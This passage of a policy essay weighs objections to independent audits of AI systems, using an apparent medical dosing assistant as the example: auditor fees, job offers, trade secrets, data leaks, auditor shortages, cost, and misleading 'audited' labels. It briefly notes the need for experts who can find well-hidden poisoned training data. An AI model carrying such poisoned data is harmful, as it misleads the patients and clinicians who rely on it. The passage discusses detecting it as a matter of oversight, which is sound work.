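**The company being audited usually pays the auditor.** Illinois and California's SB 813 both forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. They suggest limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

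Job offers can have the same effect as fees. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the final law, individual auditors may not seek or accept a job there while they are taking part in the audit, but they could join the company as soon as the audit ends.

This is the most serious objection, and nobody has a complete answer to it. The best available remedy is probably to have someone other than the company choose the auditor. For example, a hospital that plans to buy the assistant could choose the auditor and have the company pay.

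**Trade secrets** are a weaker reason to refuse access. Companies already show sensitive files to financial auditors and possible buyers. On-site review protects most of what a competitor would want, and an auditor can test the filter without reading its code. A dishonest company can also easily use secrecy as an excuse. Financial auditors may draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, and Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors do the same.

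**An auditor can leak data**, and one that serves five developers is an attractive target for thieves. The risk grows with the number of records the auditor holds, so an audit that takes 300 records off the company's premises is much safer than one that copies a million. If the auditor finds patients' names that the company failed to remove, it should tell the company.

Too few people are qualified to audit frontier models. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the experts own shares in the companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs. The shortage matters less for the assistant, because most of its programme needs pharmacists, clinicians and one competent data engineer. But it also needs people who can search for well-hidden poisoned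 data, and they are scarce.

**Small developers may not be able to afford an audit.** At an assumed $200 an hour, the 203 hours in the work programme would cost about $41,000, far less than the AAL-1 estimate but still a lot for a company with ten employees. Illinois avoids the problem by exempting small companies, but this includes companies whose products could kill someone. Scaling the work to the possible harm would be better. An audit of an assistant that only explains how to book appointments could omit most of the programme. For an assistant that recommends doses, the company should cut the open search before the reading of high-risk drug records.

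False reassurance is harder to prevent, because patients who see the word "audited" won't read the report. An auditor in Illinois could truthfully find that a developer complied with the law without opening any training records. California's SB 813 at least makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

The auditor can help by refusing to let the company shorten its conclusion. The company could truthfully call the assistant "independently audited" even if the auditor had reread only 300 records. A fuller conclusion, such as "An outside pharmacist reread 300 of 1,000,000 records, found one minor error, and did not examine how the model was trained", gives a buyer a much better idea of how far to rely on the assistant.
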